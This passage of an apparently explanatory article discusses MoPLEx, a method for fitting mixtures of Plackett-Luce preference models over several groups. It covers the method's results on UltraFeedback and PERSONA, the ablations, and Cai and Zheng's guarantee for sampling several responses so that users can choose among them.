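2. Set each group's size to its average probability over all the rankings, and train its model on every ranking, weighted by these probabilities.

Each group has its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters on top of a shared base model. Four adapters add 13.5 per cent to the number of parameters, and twelve add 40.5 per cent.

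### What MoPLEx found

In a synthetic test, each response was a list of numbers, and each group ranked responses by the number at a different position in the list. With three or four groups, a model trained on pairs assigned comparisons to groups no better than guessing, even with 100,000 pairs. Training on longer rankings recovered the groups. Pairs are difficult partly because groups often agree on them, so even someone who knew three such groups exactly could assign only about 58 per cent of single comparisons correctly.

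The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B and two datasets. UltraFeedback has rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and each criterion served as a group. PERSONA has pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles. MaxMin-RLHF and MiCRo are earlier methods that fit mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Right group, UltraFeedback | Right group, PERSONA | Pairs in right order, UltraFeedback | Pairs in right order, PERSONA |
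|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model | – | – | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| LiPO, one model | – | – | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2 | 18.4 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| MiCRo | 26.6 | 19.6 | 57.7 | 53.2 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 76.4 |

The 43.7 per cent improvement in finding groups reported in the abstract is the gap in percentage points on UltraFeedback, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The 15.2 per cent improvement in ordering responses is the average lead, also in percentage points, over the best competing method on each dataset.

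MoPLEx's 57 per cent accuracy on PERSONA is too high to come from preferences alone. A comparison has two outcomes, and a method can assign only one profile to each. If the 12 profiles are equally common and the texts don't help to identify them, no method can be right more than 2 times in 12, or 17 per cent. The earlier methods are close to that limit. MoPLEx must have used differences between the profiles' prompts or responses.

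Li and colleagues also removed one component at a time on UltraFeedback. Ordering accuracy fell from 75.0 per cent to 65.5 with a single Plackett-Luce model, to 70.7 without the generated responses and to 71.6 with pairs in place of rankings, so allowing for several groups mattered most. Without the generated responses, the method was fitting four groups to lists of four, which is beyond the limit for identifiability. It still did better than every competing method, so a non-identifiable mixture can evidently be useful for prediction.

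On PERSONA, accuracy rose from 59.6 per cent with lists of 12 to 65.1 with lists of 20 and 76.4 with lists of 26. Lists of 14 already meet the theorem's condition, but there is no sign of the sudden improvement at that length that one might expect from the theorem. Using two anchors, the least demanding setting, instead of six cut accuracy sharply, from 76.4 to 63.8 per cent.

### Serving several groups with one model

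A fitted mixture gives the developer one policy per group, but a new user's group is unknown. MoPLEx can assign a user to a group only after the user has provided a ranking. Cai and Zheng avoid the problem by having one model write $n$ responses and letting the user choose. They prove that a suitable policy, sampled $n$ times, beats any single rival response at least $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and that no method can guarantee more. The guaranteed rate is 67 per cent with two responses and 90 per cent with nine. The result holds for mixtures of Plackett-Luce models as well as for fixed rankings.

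The policy comes from a game in which $n+1$ players each submit one response and a random person picks the best. If all the players use the same policy, each wins $1/(n+1)$ of the time. If this is also an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching, so a rival who faces $n$ responses from that policy wins at most $1/(n+1)$ of the time.

With $n = 1$, this is the Nash policy, which may not benefit from additional samples. If it always gives the majority's favourite response, for example, every extra sample is a copy of the first. Cai and Zheng show that repeated sampling from a Nash policy can't guarantee a win rate meaningfully above 50 per cent. For $n$ of 2 or more, their game needs rankings instead of pairwise comparisons, because its payoffs are first-place shares on lists of $n+1$ responses.
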